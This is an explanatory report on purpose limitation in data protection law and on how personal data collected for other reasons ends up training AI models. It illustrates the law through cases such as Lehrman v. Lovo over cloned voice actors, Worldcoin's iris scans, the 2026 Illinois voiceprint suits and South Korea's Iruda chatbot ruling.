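# Purpose limitation and misrepresented data collection in AI training

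## What is purpose limitation, and how does data reach an AI developer?

Purpose limitation is a rule of data protection law. An organisation that collects information about people must say what it wants the information for, and may not later use it in ways incompatible with that purpose. The best-known version is Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which has applied since May 2018. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive already had a similar rule, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights permits the handling of personal data only for specified purposes.

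The rule matters for AI because developers, the organisations that train AI models, need very large quantities of photos, voice recordings, messages and records. People handed over much of that material for other reasons, such as to get a bill corrected, receive a diagnosis or share holiday pictures with friends. A contributor is a person whose photo, voice, text or record ends up in a dataset, whether or not they were paid. The collector is the organisation that first obtained it from them.

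The Article 29 Working Party, where the EU's national data protection regulators then met, divided purpose limitation into two parts in *European data protection authorities clarify principle of purpose limitation* (2013). A collector must specify its purposes when it collects data, and later uses must be compatible with them. The regulators reasoned that people who give data to a company usually have expectations about what the company will do with it, and that honouring those expectations has value. They also accepted that data can be useful for purposes nobody specified at the start, so a new purpose is not automatically incompatible.

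Purpose limitation therefore protects contributors' ability to foresee what will happen to their data. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in its 2022 *Digi* ruling, about a telecoms company that had copied subscribers' data into a database for testing and fixing errors. According to *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, the court found that such testing did not depart from what subscribers could legitimately expect, but that the company could not keep the copy for longer than the testing required.

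### The vocabulary, through one phone call

Suppose a customer rings her electricity supplier to dispute a bill. An automated message tells her that the company records calls to check the quality of its service. She then talks to an employee for eleven minutes.

The recording is personal data, which the European Union defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The customer's name and account number identify her, and her voice alone may do so too. The employee on the recording is equally a contributor. If the customer explains that she fell behind because of an illness, the recording also contains health data. Article 9 generally bans processing such data, with listed exceptions that include explicit consent. Removing the name and account number produces de-identified data, but it is still personal data covered by the law if someone with further information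 could link it to her.

The supplier is the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. If it hires an outside call centre to make and store the recordings on its instructions, the call centre is a processor. An organisation's role depends on what it does, so a call centre that starts training its own speech software on the recordings becomes a controller for that use, because it has chosen the purpose itself.

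Every controller needs a legal basis, one of six grounds set out in Article 6. As Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, summarise them, these are:

- the person's consent;
- necessity for a contract with that person;
- a legal duty, such as keeping tax records;
- protecting someone's life, as when a hospital needs to know what medication an unconscious patient takes;
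- a public task;
- the controller's legitimate interests.

The contract lets the supplier use the customer's address to bill her. It covers a recording of her voice much less obviously.

Consent under the GDPR means a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of agreement, made by a statement or a clear affirmative act. A customer who merely stays on the line has arguably given no such sign. The controller must be able to show that she agreed, and she must be able to withdraw consent as easily as she gave it. Legitimate interests, another legal ground, does not require her agreement. The use must be necessary for an interest of the controller or someone else, and her own interests and rights must not override that interest. A supplier that keeps calls for a few weeks so that supervisors can review a sample has a fair case for relying on this ground. Hoofnagle and his co-authors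 report that the GDPR set such demanding requirements for valid consent that many lawyers advised clients to rely on legitimate interests instead.

A controller needs a legal basis and must also comply with purpose limitation. According to the Article 29 Working Party, a company cannot make an incompatible use lawful by finding a new legal ground for it, for instance by issuing a new privacy policy. But under Article 6(4), a supplier may train a speech model on a customer's call if it asks her and she genuinely agrees. Without her consent or a statute to rely on, the supplier must weigh the new use against the old one under a five-factor compatibility test. Scientific research and statistics get more lenient treatment.

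Parts of this vocabulary may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have narrowed the definition of personal data, among other changes. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its own position in October 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, it kept the present definition and added standards for pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes that can be reversed only with a separately held key. The Council would also let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interests, with a right to object. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, calls that legal basis shaky. None of this is law yet, as Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and negotiations can start only then.

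### From contributor to model

The purpose is explained most fully when the data is collected. Article 13 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the supplier to tell the customer who it is, why it wants the data, on what legal basis, who will receive it and how long the supplier will keep it. In practice, the customer hears a short message on the phone, and the rest is in a privacy notice on a website.

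Some information is already at risk at this stage. The company may rewrite the notice next year without recording which version applied to which call, and nobody records what the customer took the words to mean, which can be a large omission. In 23 interviews summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, researchers asked European internet users about six common purposes, such as "Statistics and Analytics" and "Personalized Content", and found that most of the descriptions left out what people wanted to know. The sample is small and the wording comes from cookie banners, but a recorded phone message has even less room for explanation.

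Now suppose that three years later a vendor, a company that gathers or resells data for others, offers to buy the supplier's archive. The supplier sells the audio, perhaps with transcripts, under a contract promising that it has the right to do so. The vendor can easily end up without the notice the customer heard, dated and matched to her call, and without the list of people who have since objected.

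In principle, the law fills this gap by requiring both companies to inform her. The supplier must do so before it uses the data for a new purpose. The vendor, which never dealt with her, must tell her within a month at most what data it holds, why, and where the data came from. But the vendor need not contact her if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, as long as it protects her interests in another way, such as publishing the information. If a company has used so many sources that it cannot tell a person where their data came from, the recital to Article 14, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14*, allows it to give general information instead. A customer who asks the vendor directly has a right to "any available information" about the source, but this is of little use if the vendor kept none.

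De-identification unintentionally makes matters worse. A careful vendor removes names and account numbers before resale, as regulators encourage. But the account number also linked the recording to the notice, any consent, and any later withdrawal. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller that no longer needs to identify people does not have to keep or acquire extra information merely to comply with the regulation. The vendor can therefore lawfully remove this link. Doing so destroys the consent provenance, the record linking an item in a dataset to what its contributor was told and agreed to.

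By the time the data reaches a developer, the vendor may have pooled the supplier's archive with recordings from a bank and a hotel chain and offered it all for sale as thousands of hours of conversational English. Each source had its own privacy notice, but the buyer sees the language, the accents, the audio quality and a single licence covering everything. A developer that decides to train on the recordings is still a controller in its own right. It needs its own legal basis, and under Article 5(2) it must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the data protection principles, including purpose limitation. Most of the evidence it needs is held by the organisations that collected the recordings.

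Contracts could pass the evidence along with the data. Hoofnagle and his co-authors argue that the GDPR makes protections follow the data, because companies must vet their service providers and limit by contract what those providers may do with it. That holds best between a controller and the processors it instructs. The GDPR doesn't require the same kind of contract when one controller sells data to another, and the buyer often has only the seller's promise as evidence. The law covers organisations established in the EU, and others that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. A foreign developer that does neither and only buys a dataset may also fall outside the law.

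In the last step, training, the developer's software adjusts the model's numerical parameters to fit the recordings. The parameters contain no record of which promise was made on which call. A firm that later licenses the model gets, at best, a general description of the training data. If the customer withdraws her consent, the earlier processing remains lawful under Article 7(3), but it is far less clear what the developer must do about the finished model.

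Some data reaches the developer more directly. A chat service that trains on its own users' messages is both collector and developer, so the notice can't be lost in a transfer, and any dispute is about what the notice said. A developer that copies pages from the public web does so without a vendor and usually has no contact with the contributors.

### Consent and copyright permission

Sellers often describe a dataset as "licensed", which usually refers to copyright. A copyright licence is permission to copy and use a work from whoever owns the rights in it. Consent in data protection comes from the person the data is about, who is often someone else. For example, the photographer owns the copyright in a portrait, but consent to use the sitter's data comes from the sitter. Similarly, the rights in a supplier's call recordings belong to the supplier, if anyone, and it can license them to a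 vendor without the customer having agreed.

Consent can also be in place when copyright permission is missing. A singer may give informed consent to a developer's use of her voice while the publisher that owns the song has not agreed. A copyright licence normally binds the owner for its agreed term, whereas a contributor can withdraw consent at any time. The separation between the two permissions is explicit in some widely used licences. For example, the Creative Commons licences that many photographers attach to pictures online do not license the privacy rights of the people in them. A developer that has cleared the copyright may not have checked whether those people consented.

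### False, vague and abandoned purposes

With the same archive of calls, the supplier could go wrong in three quite different ways.

The company might have signed its contract with the vendor before the customer called, yet played her a message that mentioned only quality checks. This is misrepresented collection, because she was told something false or misleading about the intended use. Any consent she gave was not informed, and the wrong is complete when the call ends, whatever happens to the recording afterwards.

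Or the message might say that the company keeps calls "to improve our services", which may well be true but gives her almost no information. Regulators have long objected to such wording. The WSGR Data Advisor's *European Regulators Opine on Purpose Limitation Principle* (2013), a law firm's summary of the Working Party's full opinion, lists "marketing", "IT-security" and "further research" among the descriptions to avoid, and Hoofnagle and colleagues add "product development" and "optimizing services". If the purpose is this vague, there is nothing specific to compare the sale with when the vendor comes along, and almost any use looks like a continuation of the first.

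A collector that plans to train a model can disclose that plan, even if it does not know which patterns the model will find. Collectors do have a serious argument that they cannot always know in advance what their data will be good for, because machine learning is meant to find patterns nobody anticipated. Some big data enthusiasts have urged legislators to drop purpose limitation for that reason. Hoofnagle and his co-authors acknowledge that the rule "strikes at the heart of information-intensive industries" and treat its survival in the GDPR as a political choice in favour of privacy.

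Finally, the supplier may have been honest about why it collected the data. For example, it may have recorded calls for three years to check quality, then received an offer for the recordings. Using data for a different purpose from the one it was collected for is called purpose drift. The term also covers data whose first description was false, but drift can happen without any dishonesty at the start, and the people who decide on the new use are often not the ones who wrote the notice.

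A developer cannot tell a notice that was honest when given and later abandoned from one that was false from the beginning. Either way, the dataset comes with a message about quality checks, if it comes with one at all. The difference is when the supplier decided to sell the data, and only the supplier's own files show that.

### Other legal routes to the same conduct

Outside Europe, other laws cover much of this behaviour. The United States has no general federal data protection statute. According to Hoofnagle and his co-authors, American companies may generally collect and use data unless a law forbids it, while European companies may do so only within the rules. Outside regulated fields such as credit reporting, the main federal check has been the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company tells consumers it will use recordings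 only for quality checks and then sells them, the Commission can treat the broken promise as deception.

This works well against false statements and broken promises, but much less well against vague ones, because a company that promised almost nothing is hard to accuse of breaking its word. American companies have also typically rewritten their privacy policies when they find a new use for data and treated continued use of the service as agreement, which European regulators ruled out in 2013. Some US states have since gone further, and California's privacy statute now restricts uses that are incompatible with the purpose a business disclosed.

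South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act is closer to the European model. It forbids an organisation from using personal information beyond the purpose it was collected for, unless the person separately consents or another listed exception applies. Since 2020 it has also allowed further use without new consent if that use is reasonably related to the original purpose, so Korean companies and regulators, like European ones, argue about how closely related the two purposes must be.

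## What are people told when their data is collected for AI?

Whether a new use of data is compatible with the original one depends on what contributors were told when the data was collected. The GDPR sets out what they must be told, but contributors to AI projects have often received much less, such as a few chat messages from an anonymous buyer or a stranger's invitation to try out a phone.

### What a complete notice contains

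Like the electricity supplier, an organisation that obtains data directly from someone must state its identity, purposes, legal basis, recipients and retention period. Article 13 also requires it to give its contact details, say whether the data will leave the EU, and explain the person's rights, which include seeing the data, demanding its erasure in some circumstances, withdrawing consent and complaining to a regulator. The organisation must provide all this in plain language when it collects the data.

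If the organisation relies on consent, that consent is informed under Recital 42 only if the person knows at least who the controller is and what it wants the data for. The European Data Protection Board added in its 2020 guidelines on consent that the person must also be told the names of any other controllers that want to rely on the same consent. Describing recipients only by category, such as "speech technology companies", can satisfy Article 13, but a company that buys the recordings cannot rely on the consent of someone who was never told its name.

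Suppose a company pays a man to read sentences aloud. It might misstate the purpose, telling him that it is testing microphones when it is building a copy of his voice. It might describe the purpose correctly but recruit him through an agency that withholds the client's name. Everything he hears might then be true, but he has no chance to refuse a client he objects to. Or the company might disclose its purpose and its name but not its plan to sell the recordings to others.

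Some collectors write long, specific forms, as Sony did for FHIBE, its set of photographs for testing image models for bias. In the disputes below, people were given much less information.

### Lehrman v. Lovo

Linnea Sage and Paul Lehrman are New York voice actors. In 2019 and 2020, each sold recordings to an anonymous buyer on Fiverr, an online freelance marketplace. Both buyers were from Lovo, a company in Berkeley, California, whose software, Genny, reads text aloud in realistic voices. The actors later sued. What follows is largely their account as described in *Opinion and Order* (Oetken, 2025), because the judge had to presume at that stage of the case that the facts in their complaint were true.

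The buyer who contacted Sage on 29 October 2019 used the name "tomlsg". The actors say this was Tom Lee, one of Lovo's founders. When Sage asked what the recordings were for, the buyer replied that they were "test scripts for radio ads" which "will only be consumed internally, so will not require rights of any sort". She asked for confirmation that nobody would broadcast them, got the same answer, and delivered the recordings.

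In May 2020 a second account, "User25199087", hired Lehrman. Lovo's lawyers later identified the user as an employee. Lehrman was told the work was for "academic research purposes only". He asked for a guarantee that the buyer would use the scripts only for that project, and asked whether anyone would repurpose them in a different order. He sent the files only after the employee reassured him on both points.

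Lovo paid Lehrman $1,200. Oetken put Sage's fee at $400, but the BBC's *Federal judge says voice-over artists' AI lawsuit can move forward* reports $800.

The dates suggest that Lovo's description was false from the beginning. In early 2020 Lovo played one of Sage's recordings beside a clone of her voice in a pitch to investors, then posted the presentation on YouTube. In April 2020 a trade publication reported the launch of Lovo's voice-over platform. The approach to Lehrman, which mentioned academic research, came a month later. This looks much more like misrepresented collection than purpose drift, although a company could run a research project alongside a commercial product, and no court has heard evidence on the point.

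Neither actor knew about this for years. On 11 July 2023 they were driving and listening to a podcast about the Hollywood strikes. The hosts interviewed an AI chatbot about how AI would affect jobs in the industry, and it answered in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. "We needed to pull the car over," he told the BBC. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had helped produce the podcast, confirmed that the voice came from a paid Lovo subscription.

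The couple then found that Lovo was offering his voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman". The actors allege that Kyle Snow was the software's default voice. After their lawyers complained in August 2023, Lovo acknowledged that it had made both voices from the Fiverr recordings. It called its use "fully permissioned" and said that sales were negligible and that it had removed the voices. The actors dispute that it removed them.

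They sued in May 2024. On 10 July 2025 Oetken decided which of their claims could continue.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Went forward | The chat messages covered the recordings, the price and the limits on use |
| New York Civil Rights Law, which requires written consent for commercial use of a voice | Went forward | The law covers digital copies of living people's voices |
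| New York consumer protection law | Went forward | Lovo allegedly sold subscribers commercial rights it did not have |
| Copyright in Sage's recording, which Lovo used in its promotion | Went forward | The basic Fiverr licence did not cover promotion |
| Copyright, for training Genny on the recordings | Dismissed, with permission to amend | The actors had not explained what training involves or which right it infringed |
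| Copyright, for the cloned voices | Dismissed | Copyright in a recording does not extend to an imitation of its sounds |
| Federal trademark and false advertising law | Dismissed | The actors' voices were the product they sold, not a brand, and the advertising claims failed too |
| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim, and the actors showed no loss of the kind New York compensates |
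| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law takes the place of such claims |

Oetken granted Lovo's request to dismiss the copyright claims over training data but allowed the actors to try again with more detail. The BBC incorrectly reported that those claims would go forward. The law professor Tushnet, in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP, rejecting TM and (most)*, also reads the opinion as dismissing them and counts one surviving copyright claim, about Lovo's promotional use of Sage's recording.

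The false assurances helped the actors less than one might expect. Under New York law, someone who makes a promise without meaning to keep it is usually liable only for breaking the contract. To sue for fraud as well, the actors would have needed a false statement about some existing fact outside the contract and an out-of-pocket loss, but Lovo had paid them what it agreed to pay. They also could not use consumer protection law against what Lovo had told them, because they had dealt with the company as sellers. Their consumer protection claim continued only because of what Lovo had told its own customers.

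The contract claim deals most directly with purpose, and it exists because both actors asked what their recordings were for. Fiverr's standard terms for voice-over work let a buyer use a recording "forever and for any purpose" apart from advertising spots. Lovo argued that this allowed it to train Genny. Oetken thought it plausible that the parties had agreed on narrower limits in their messages, and wrote that making test scripts for radio ads plainly does not include building commercial AI models. An actor who accepted the job without asking would have had only the standard terms to rely on.

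Lovo's anonymity did not free it from the contract, because a screen name can count as a signature in New York. It did keep the actors from discovering what had happened, so Oetken held that the three-year limit for copyright claims began only when they heard the podcast. The one-year limit for claims about a person's voice does not depend on when the person finds out, but those claims survived because Genny kept producing new clips in the actors' voices. Tushnet doubts that such claims apply broadly, because she reads New York's law as covering the use of a voice in advertising but not the underlying product. If she is right, a company that trained on a voice without advertising with it might not be liable under that law.

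The actors filed a second amended complaint on 31 July 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright cases. Lovo again asked Oetken to dismiss the training claim. In Lovo's *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), its lawyers called the new version "conclusory, speculative, and factually unmoored" from publicly available information.

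Oetken never ruled on that request. A hearing was due on 16 June 2026, but on 27 May Lovo filed for liquidation under US Chapter 7 bankruptcy. Its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) invoked the automatic stay, which halts lawsuits against a bankrupt company, and Oetken paused the case the next day. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). Those assets would cover the debts it listed many times over, but not a large award to a class of voice actors.

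### Face scans, iris scans and drone images

In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported on the collection of face scans for Google. The company wanted face unlock on its Pixel 4 phone to work equally well for people with darker skin, for whom face recognition has often worked worse. Temporary workers hired through the staffing agency Randstad offered passers-by $5 gift cards to be scanned. Some of these workers told the newspaper that their supervisors had sent them to approach homeless people in Atlanta, told them to hurry people through the consent form, and encouraged them to present the task as a game and conceal that the phone was recording. Google suspended the collection and said it was investigating.

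This evidence comes from several workers, and Google did have a written consent form. If the workers were right, the sales pitch contradicted the form, and most people probably acted on the pitch. Anyone who later checked the paperwork would have found a signed form with a reasonable description of the project.

World, known until 2024 as Worldcoin, is a much larger case. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, built a spherical camera called the Orb that photographs a person's face and irises and turns the iris pattern into a code. The person can then use the code to prove online that they are a unique human. In many countries, people received cryptocurrency for taking part. MIT Technology Review investigated the early trials in 2022 and concluded that the company's representatives had used deceptive marketing, collected more personal data than the company acknowledged, and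 failed to obtain meaningful informed consent.

Regulators later found fault with much of the notice. Spain's data protection authority ordered a temporary halt in March 2024, after complaints that people had received too little information, that operators had scanned minors and that participants could not withdraw consent. In May 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered the project to stop scanning there, after 8,302 people had taken part. The consent form and privacy notice were not available in Chinese, and the operators did not explain them. The commissioner also objected to the company's plan to keep data for up to ten years to train the AI models behind its verification process. South Korea's regulator fined the Worldcoin Foundation and Tools for Humanity about 1.1 billion won in September 2024, partly because they had not properly told people why they were collecting the data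 or how long they would keep it.

Bavaria's regulator, which leads the EU's oversight of the project, ordered World in December 2024 to offer GDPR-compliant deletion and to erase some data it had collected without a sufficient legal basis. World appealed. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data collected there. The company says it deletes the images by default and that the remaining codes cannot identify anyone. This addresses some of the concern about leaks, but not the problem that some people in Hong Kong could not read the form.

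Project Maven was a US Defense Department programme to detect objects in drone footage automatically. Google worked on it under a contract that it decided in 2018 not to renew, after staff protests. The Intercept reported in February 2019 that Google had used gig workers to label objects in images for the project through Figure Eight, a platform that divides large jobs into small online tasks. The workers did not know that the work was for the military.

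Data protection law deals with this awkwardly. A worker who draws a box around a lorry supplies labour, and the box contains little or no information about her. She would normally have no claim under purpose limitation, even though a hidden client can matter as much to her as to someone selling recordings of their own voice. The project used data about the people filmed from the air, and nobody gave them a notice either. Platforms for this kind of work routinely keep the client's name confidential, so workers can stay uninformed without anyone deciding to deceive them.

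### How paid collection states its purpose

Companies now also openly recruit and pay people to contribute data for AI training. These contributors know that AI is involved, which removes the crudest kind of deception and improves on the terms under which the South Korean company Scatter Lab gathered the private chats it later used to build a chatbot. Disclosure is now usually weakest on who will get the data and what they will build with it.

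Neon, an app that rose to the top ranks of Apple's US store in September 2025, paid people to let it record their phone calls. TechCrunch reported that users could earn 30 cents a minute for calls to other Neon users and up to $30 a day for calls to anyone else. Neon told users in its terms that the buyers were "AI companies" and that the purpose was to develop, train, test and improve machine learning models, AI tools and related technologies. Users granted Neon a "worldwide, exclusive, irrevocable, transferable" licence to their recordings, with the right to sublicense them "through multiple tiers".

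By the GDPR's standards, Neon did much better than Lovo because it was open about selling the data. But the stated purpose covers nearly everything an AI company might do with a voice, including cloning it. The buyers are unnamed, and each could pass the recordings on. An irrevocable licence also conflicts with the right to withdraw consent, which a European controller cannot remove by contract. Neon said it recorded only its own user's side of a call unless both people had the app. It went offline within days, after TechCrunch found that users could access other people's phone numbers, recordings and transcripts.

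Google uses far more specific wording for the products that let customers copy a voice. The speaker has to record a statement that includes the words "I consent to Google using this voice to create a synthetic voice model". The statement appears in Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026), which the law firm filed against Google in a case discussed below. A person reading it aloud learns who will use the recording and what the company will make from it, and is unlikely to mistake the purpose for research or a radio test. A developer that knows what it is building can therefore state the essential purpose in one sentence, though a complete notice would also need to say how long Google will keep the model and how the speaker could withdraw.

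Data companies pay people to film themselves folding laundry or washing dishes, often with a camera on the head, to give household robots examples of these movements. These contributors can read the terms and accept the fee, but a child who walks through the kitchen, or a visitor whose letters are on the table, has agreed to nothing. Article 13 requires the company to notify every person whose data it collects. Telling contributors to film alone is a poor substitute, because it leaves them to enforce the rule in their own homes.

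### The 2026 lawsuits over voice data

Contributors in these paid collections at least received some text, but seven Illinois residents say they received none. Meisel (2026) reports in *Tech giants sued over 'stealing' voices of well-known journalists, voice actors* that they filed nine class actions in Chicago's federal court between 11 and 13 May 2026. The defendants are Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Google with its parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. The plaintiffs include the broadcaster Carol Marin, the podcaster Yohance Lacour, who won a Pulitzer Prize, and Lindsey Dorcus, who has narrated more than 200 audiobooks. They allege that the companies trained commercial voice models on their recordings without telling or asking them.

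The suits rely mainly on Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). Before a private company collects a voiceprint (a measurement of a voice that identifies the speaker), it must give written notice of the specific purpose and duration and obtain a written release. These requirements resemble a short version of Article 13 with compulsory consent. A company that violates them owes $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one (Quasim, 2026, *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training*).

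Most of the argument will be about whether training a speech model involves a voiceprint. In the suit against Google, the plaintiffs rely on the company's research papers. Google's software first converts a recording into a series of short codes, and Google's researchers wrote that these codes capture details such as "speaker characteristics". A model then learns to predict which code comes next. The plaintiffs conclude that the trained model contains their voiceprints. They also cite the spoken consent statement as proof that Google knew how to ask for consent, and allege that it asked only for voices it paid for.

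This shows that a model could absorb features of a speaker's voice, but not that Google's models absorbed Carol Marin's. The plaintiffs make that claim "on information and belief", the standard phrase for something they believe but cannot yet prove, because only Google knows which recordings it used. Their demands include that Google identify the sources of its voice training data and either destroy its voice models or retrain them without the disputed recordings.

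The defendants have used this gap in their defense. Apple's lawyers argued that the plaintiffs "allege only that their recordings are available on the internet" and offered no facts suggesting that Apple had trained on them. Meta said that it informs people about how it uses their data and called the claim against it incorrect. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reported that Google and Meta asked the judges in late July to dismiss the suits.

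Apple's objection is fair under ordinary pleading rules, but a person who never received a notice usually cannot find out whether a developer used her recording. Without that information, she may not get far enough in court to make the developer disclose it. Lehrman and Sage avoided this problem only by chance, because Lovo sold recognisable copies of their voices and one of the copies turned up on a podcast.

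By August the nine cases were before seven judges, and Apple had asked for a single judge to hear them all. In October *When a voice becomes data* (Onley and Yelovets, 2026) still described the allegations as unproven. There is little precedent. Meisel reports that the first BIPA settlement over voiceprints came only in 2023, when the grocer Whole Foods paid $300,000 to 330 warehouse workers whose voices it had used to check their identities. Those voiceprints existed to identify people, but it is much less clear that a model trained on thousands of speakers exists for that purpose.

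David Greene, a former presenter on the US public radio network NPR, has brought a separate suit in California. He says Google copied his voice for the male host in NotebookLM, a product that turns documents into podcast-style conversations. Google has said the voice is based on a professional actor it hired and paid. Radio Ink's *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (2026) reports that a judge refused to dismiss the suit in October 2026. If Google is right, its records from the hired actor should settle much of the dispute.

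Two other cases against Meta, both in California, concern people who used its services. In June 2026 a federal judge let an Illinois woman's voiceprint claims continue because the two sides still disputed whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a form that could identify her, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*. In September Meta won a case about voiceprints it had allegedly captured through its messaging services. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that the judge found the plaintiff had agreed to the use of his personal data when he opened his account.

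## Does a broadly worded purpose cover AI training?

A company can try to cover future uses of its data with a broad phrase such as "developing new services". A regulator and a court in South Korea have considered this tactic in the case of Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up that trained a chatbot on private messages people had uploaded for dating advice. Jeon, Go and Namgung (2022) describe the case as the first in South Korea about whether AI training falls outside the purpose for which a company collected personal data.

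### Dating advice and a chatbot

Scatter Lab ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, that analyzed users' conversations from KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging service, to show how interested the other person seemed. Science of Love had reached 7.5 million downloads by 2020, according to Verdict. Both apps' privacy policies listed "new service development" among the purposes for using the data. *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, by the lawyer Park (2021), explains that Scatter Lab treated logging in as consent to this use. The other person in the conversation may never have logged in or even heard of the app.

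Between February 2020 and January 2021 the company used these chats to build and run Iruda, also known as Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. Jo reports two uses in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The company trained the model on about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 users, without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. It also put about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties into a response database, and the software sent one of them as each reply. A stranger could therefore receive a sentence that a woman had written to someone she was dating.

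Iruda attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*. Iruda also made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks, and press coverage led South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission to open an investigation on 12 January 2021. As with Lovo's cloned voices, people learned how the company had used their data only because it released a product that attracted attention.

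Three days later Scatter Lab promised to discard the database and the conversation model once the investigations were over. It also offered to delete the chats of any user who asked. Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* also reports the company's defence that no personal information could leak, because it had de-identified the database and split it into separate sentences, and the model stored only numerical values. The commission later rejected the company's account of the training data.

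Koo's article reports the company's promise but is not evidence that the company kept it. Jo's report on the commission's decision mentions corrective orders but does not list an order to destroy the model. In October 2022, Scatter Lab launched Iruda 2.0 on its own platform, as Lee reports in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*.

### What users could foresee

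The commission announced its decision on 28 April 2021. It found eight violations and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won (about $93,000), made up of a penalty of 55.5 million won and fines of 47.8 million won.

The commission rejected Scatter Lab's reliance on the phrase "new service development." It reasoned that users had not agreed to the use of their messages in a service like Iruda just by logging in. The phrase also did not let them anticipate such a use, so they lost control over their information and risked harm they could not predict. The commission concluded that Scatter Lab had used the data beyond the purpose for which it was collected. Park reports that the commission doubted that users had agreed to a new service that could reveal their conversations to other people, which helps to explain the decision.

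The decision thus rests on how different the two products were as well as on the wording. A Science of Love user expected software to read her messages, because that was the service, but she had much less reason to expect a chatbot to send them to strangers. The commission did not have to decide whether the same phrase would have covered a smaller change, such as a second app that scored conversations between friends. Its chairperson, Yoon Jong-in, still drew a fairly broad lesson, saying that companies may not indiscriminately use information from one service for others.

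The commission also found that Scatter Lab had:

- collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent, both in the two apps and in its work on Iruda;
- processed information about users' sex lives without separate consent;
- kept the data of people who had closed their accounts, and failed to delete or set apart the data of people inactive for more than a year;
- published AI models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, together with 1,431 chat sentences that included 22 first names and 34 locations.

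Verdict puts the number of children at 200,000. A better description of the purpose would not have made their consent valid, because Korean law requires a guardian to consent for a child under 14, and a guardian who never saw the policy could not have consented to it.

The total payment comes to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users. The amount may be low partly because of how Korean law then capped the larger kind of penalty. Until 2023, the cap was 3% of the revenue related to the violation, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Kim & Chang. It is now 3% of total revenue, and a company has to prove which revenue is unrelated to the violation.

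Experts disagreed about the case while the commission was considering it. Park explains that companies often do not know what they will build when they collect data, and later find it hard to ask everyone for consent again, so they write consent terms in abstract language. If regulators reject those terms, the company has data it cannot use. This is a real problem for a firm that bought its data or lost touch with the people in it, but Scatter Lab ran the apps its users had installed. After the scandal, it planned to announce follow-up measures through those apps and to strengthen its consent procedure. It could have asked for consent through the apps before it trained Iruda.

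### The users' lawsuit

Some users also sued. Kang reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* that 286 people had applied to join the suit by 21 January 2021. Chambers notes that South Korea's privacy act has no class action for damages, although English-language reports often call this suit a class action. Only people who bring a claim can receive money.

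On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the plaintiffs, finding that Scatter Lab had not obtained clear, meaningful consent, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The awards ranged from 100,000 won (about $73) to 400,000 won each, as Lee (2025) reports in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*. These sums are modest compared with the statutory damages of up to 3 million won that Korean law allows without proof of financial loss, but they are hundreds of times larger than the regulator's penalty per user. If all 600,000 users had won the lowest amount, Scatter Lab would have owed 60 billion won.

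The company argued that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that training the chatbot was scientific research. It needed both defences because Korean law lets an organisation process pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research or archiving in the public interest. IAPP's *Pseudonymization as a gateway to AI data use* contrasts this with practice under the GDPR, where pseudonymisation is one safeguard among several and a company still needs a legal basis for the training. In South Korea, pseudonymisation is itself a condition for permitting secondary use.

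The court rejected both arguments. Hogan Lovells' summary gives the outcome without the judges' reasons, but the commission's earlier findings show that the first argument was weak. Scatter Lab had left names, phone numbers and addresses in the training data, and the sentences it posted on GitHub still contained first names and neighbourhoods. Park thinks nobody can reliably find and remove all the personal information in free text. A chat message may identify its writer through a nickname, a workplace or a story that only one person could tell.

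The argument that Scatter Lab was doing scientific research is stronger. Korean law counts technology development as scientific research, so a profit motive alone does not exclude a company. Training a language model might qualify on some facts. The response database is much harder to describe as research, because Scatter Lab was using the women's sentences to run a public product, and any experiment had ended.

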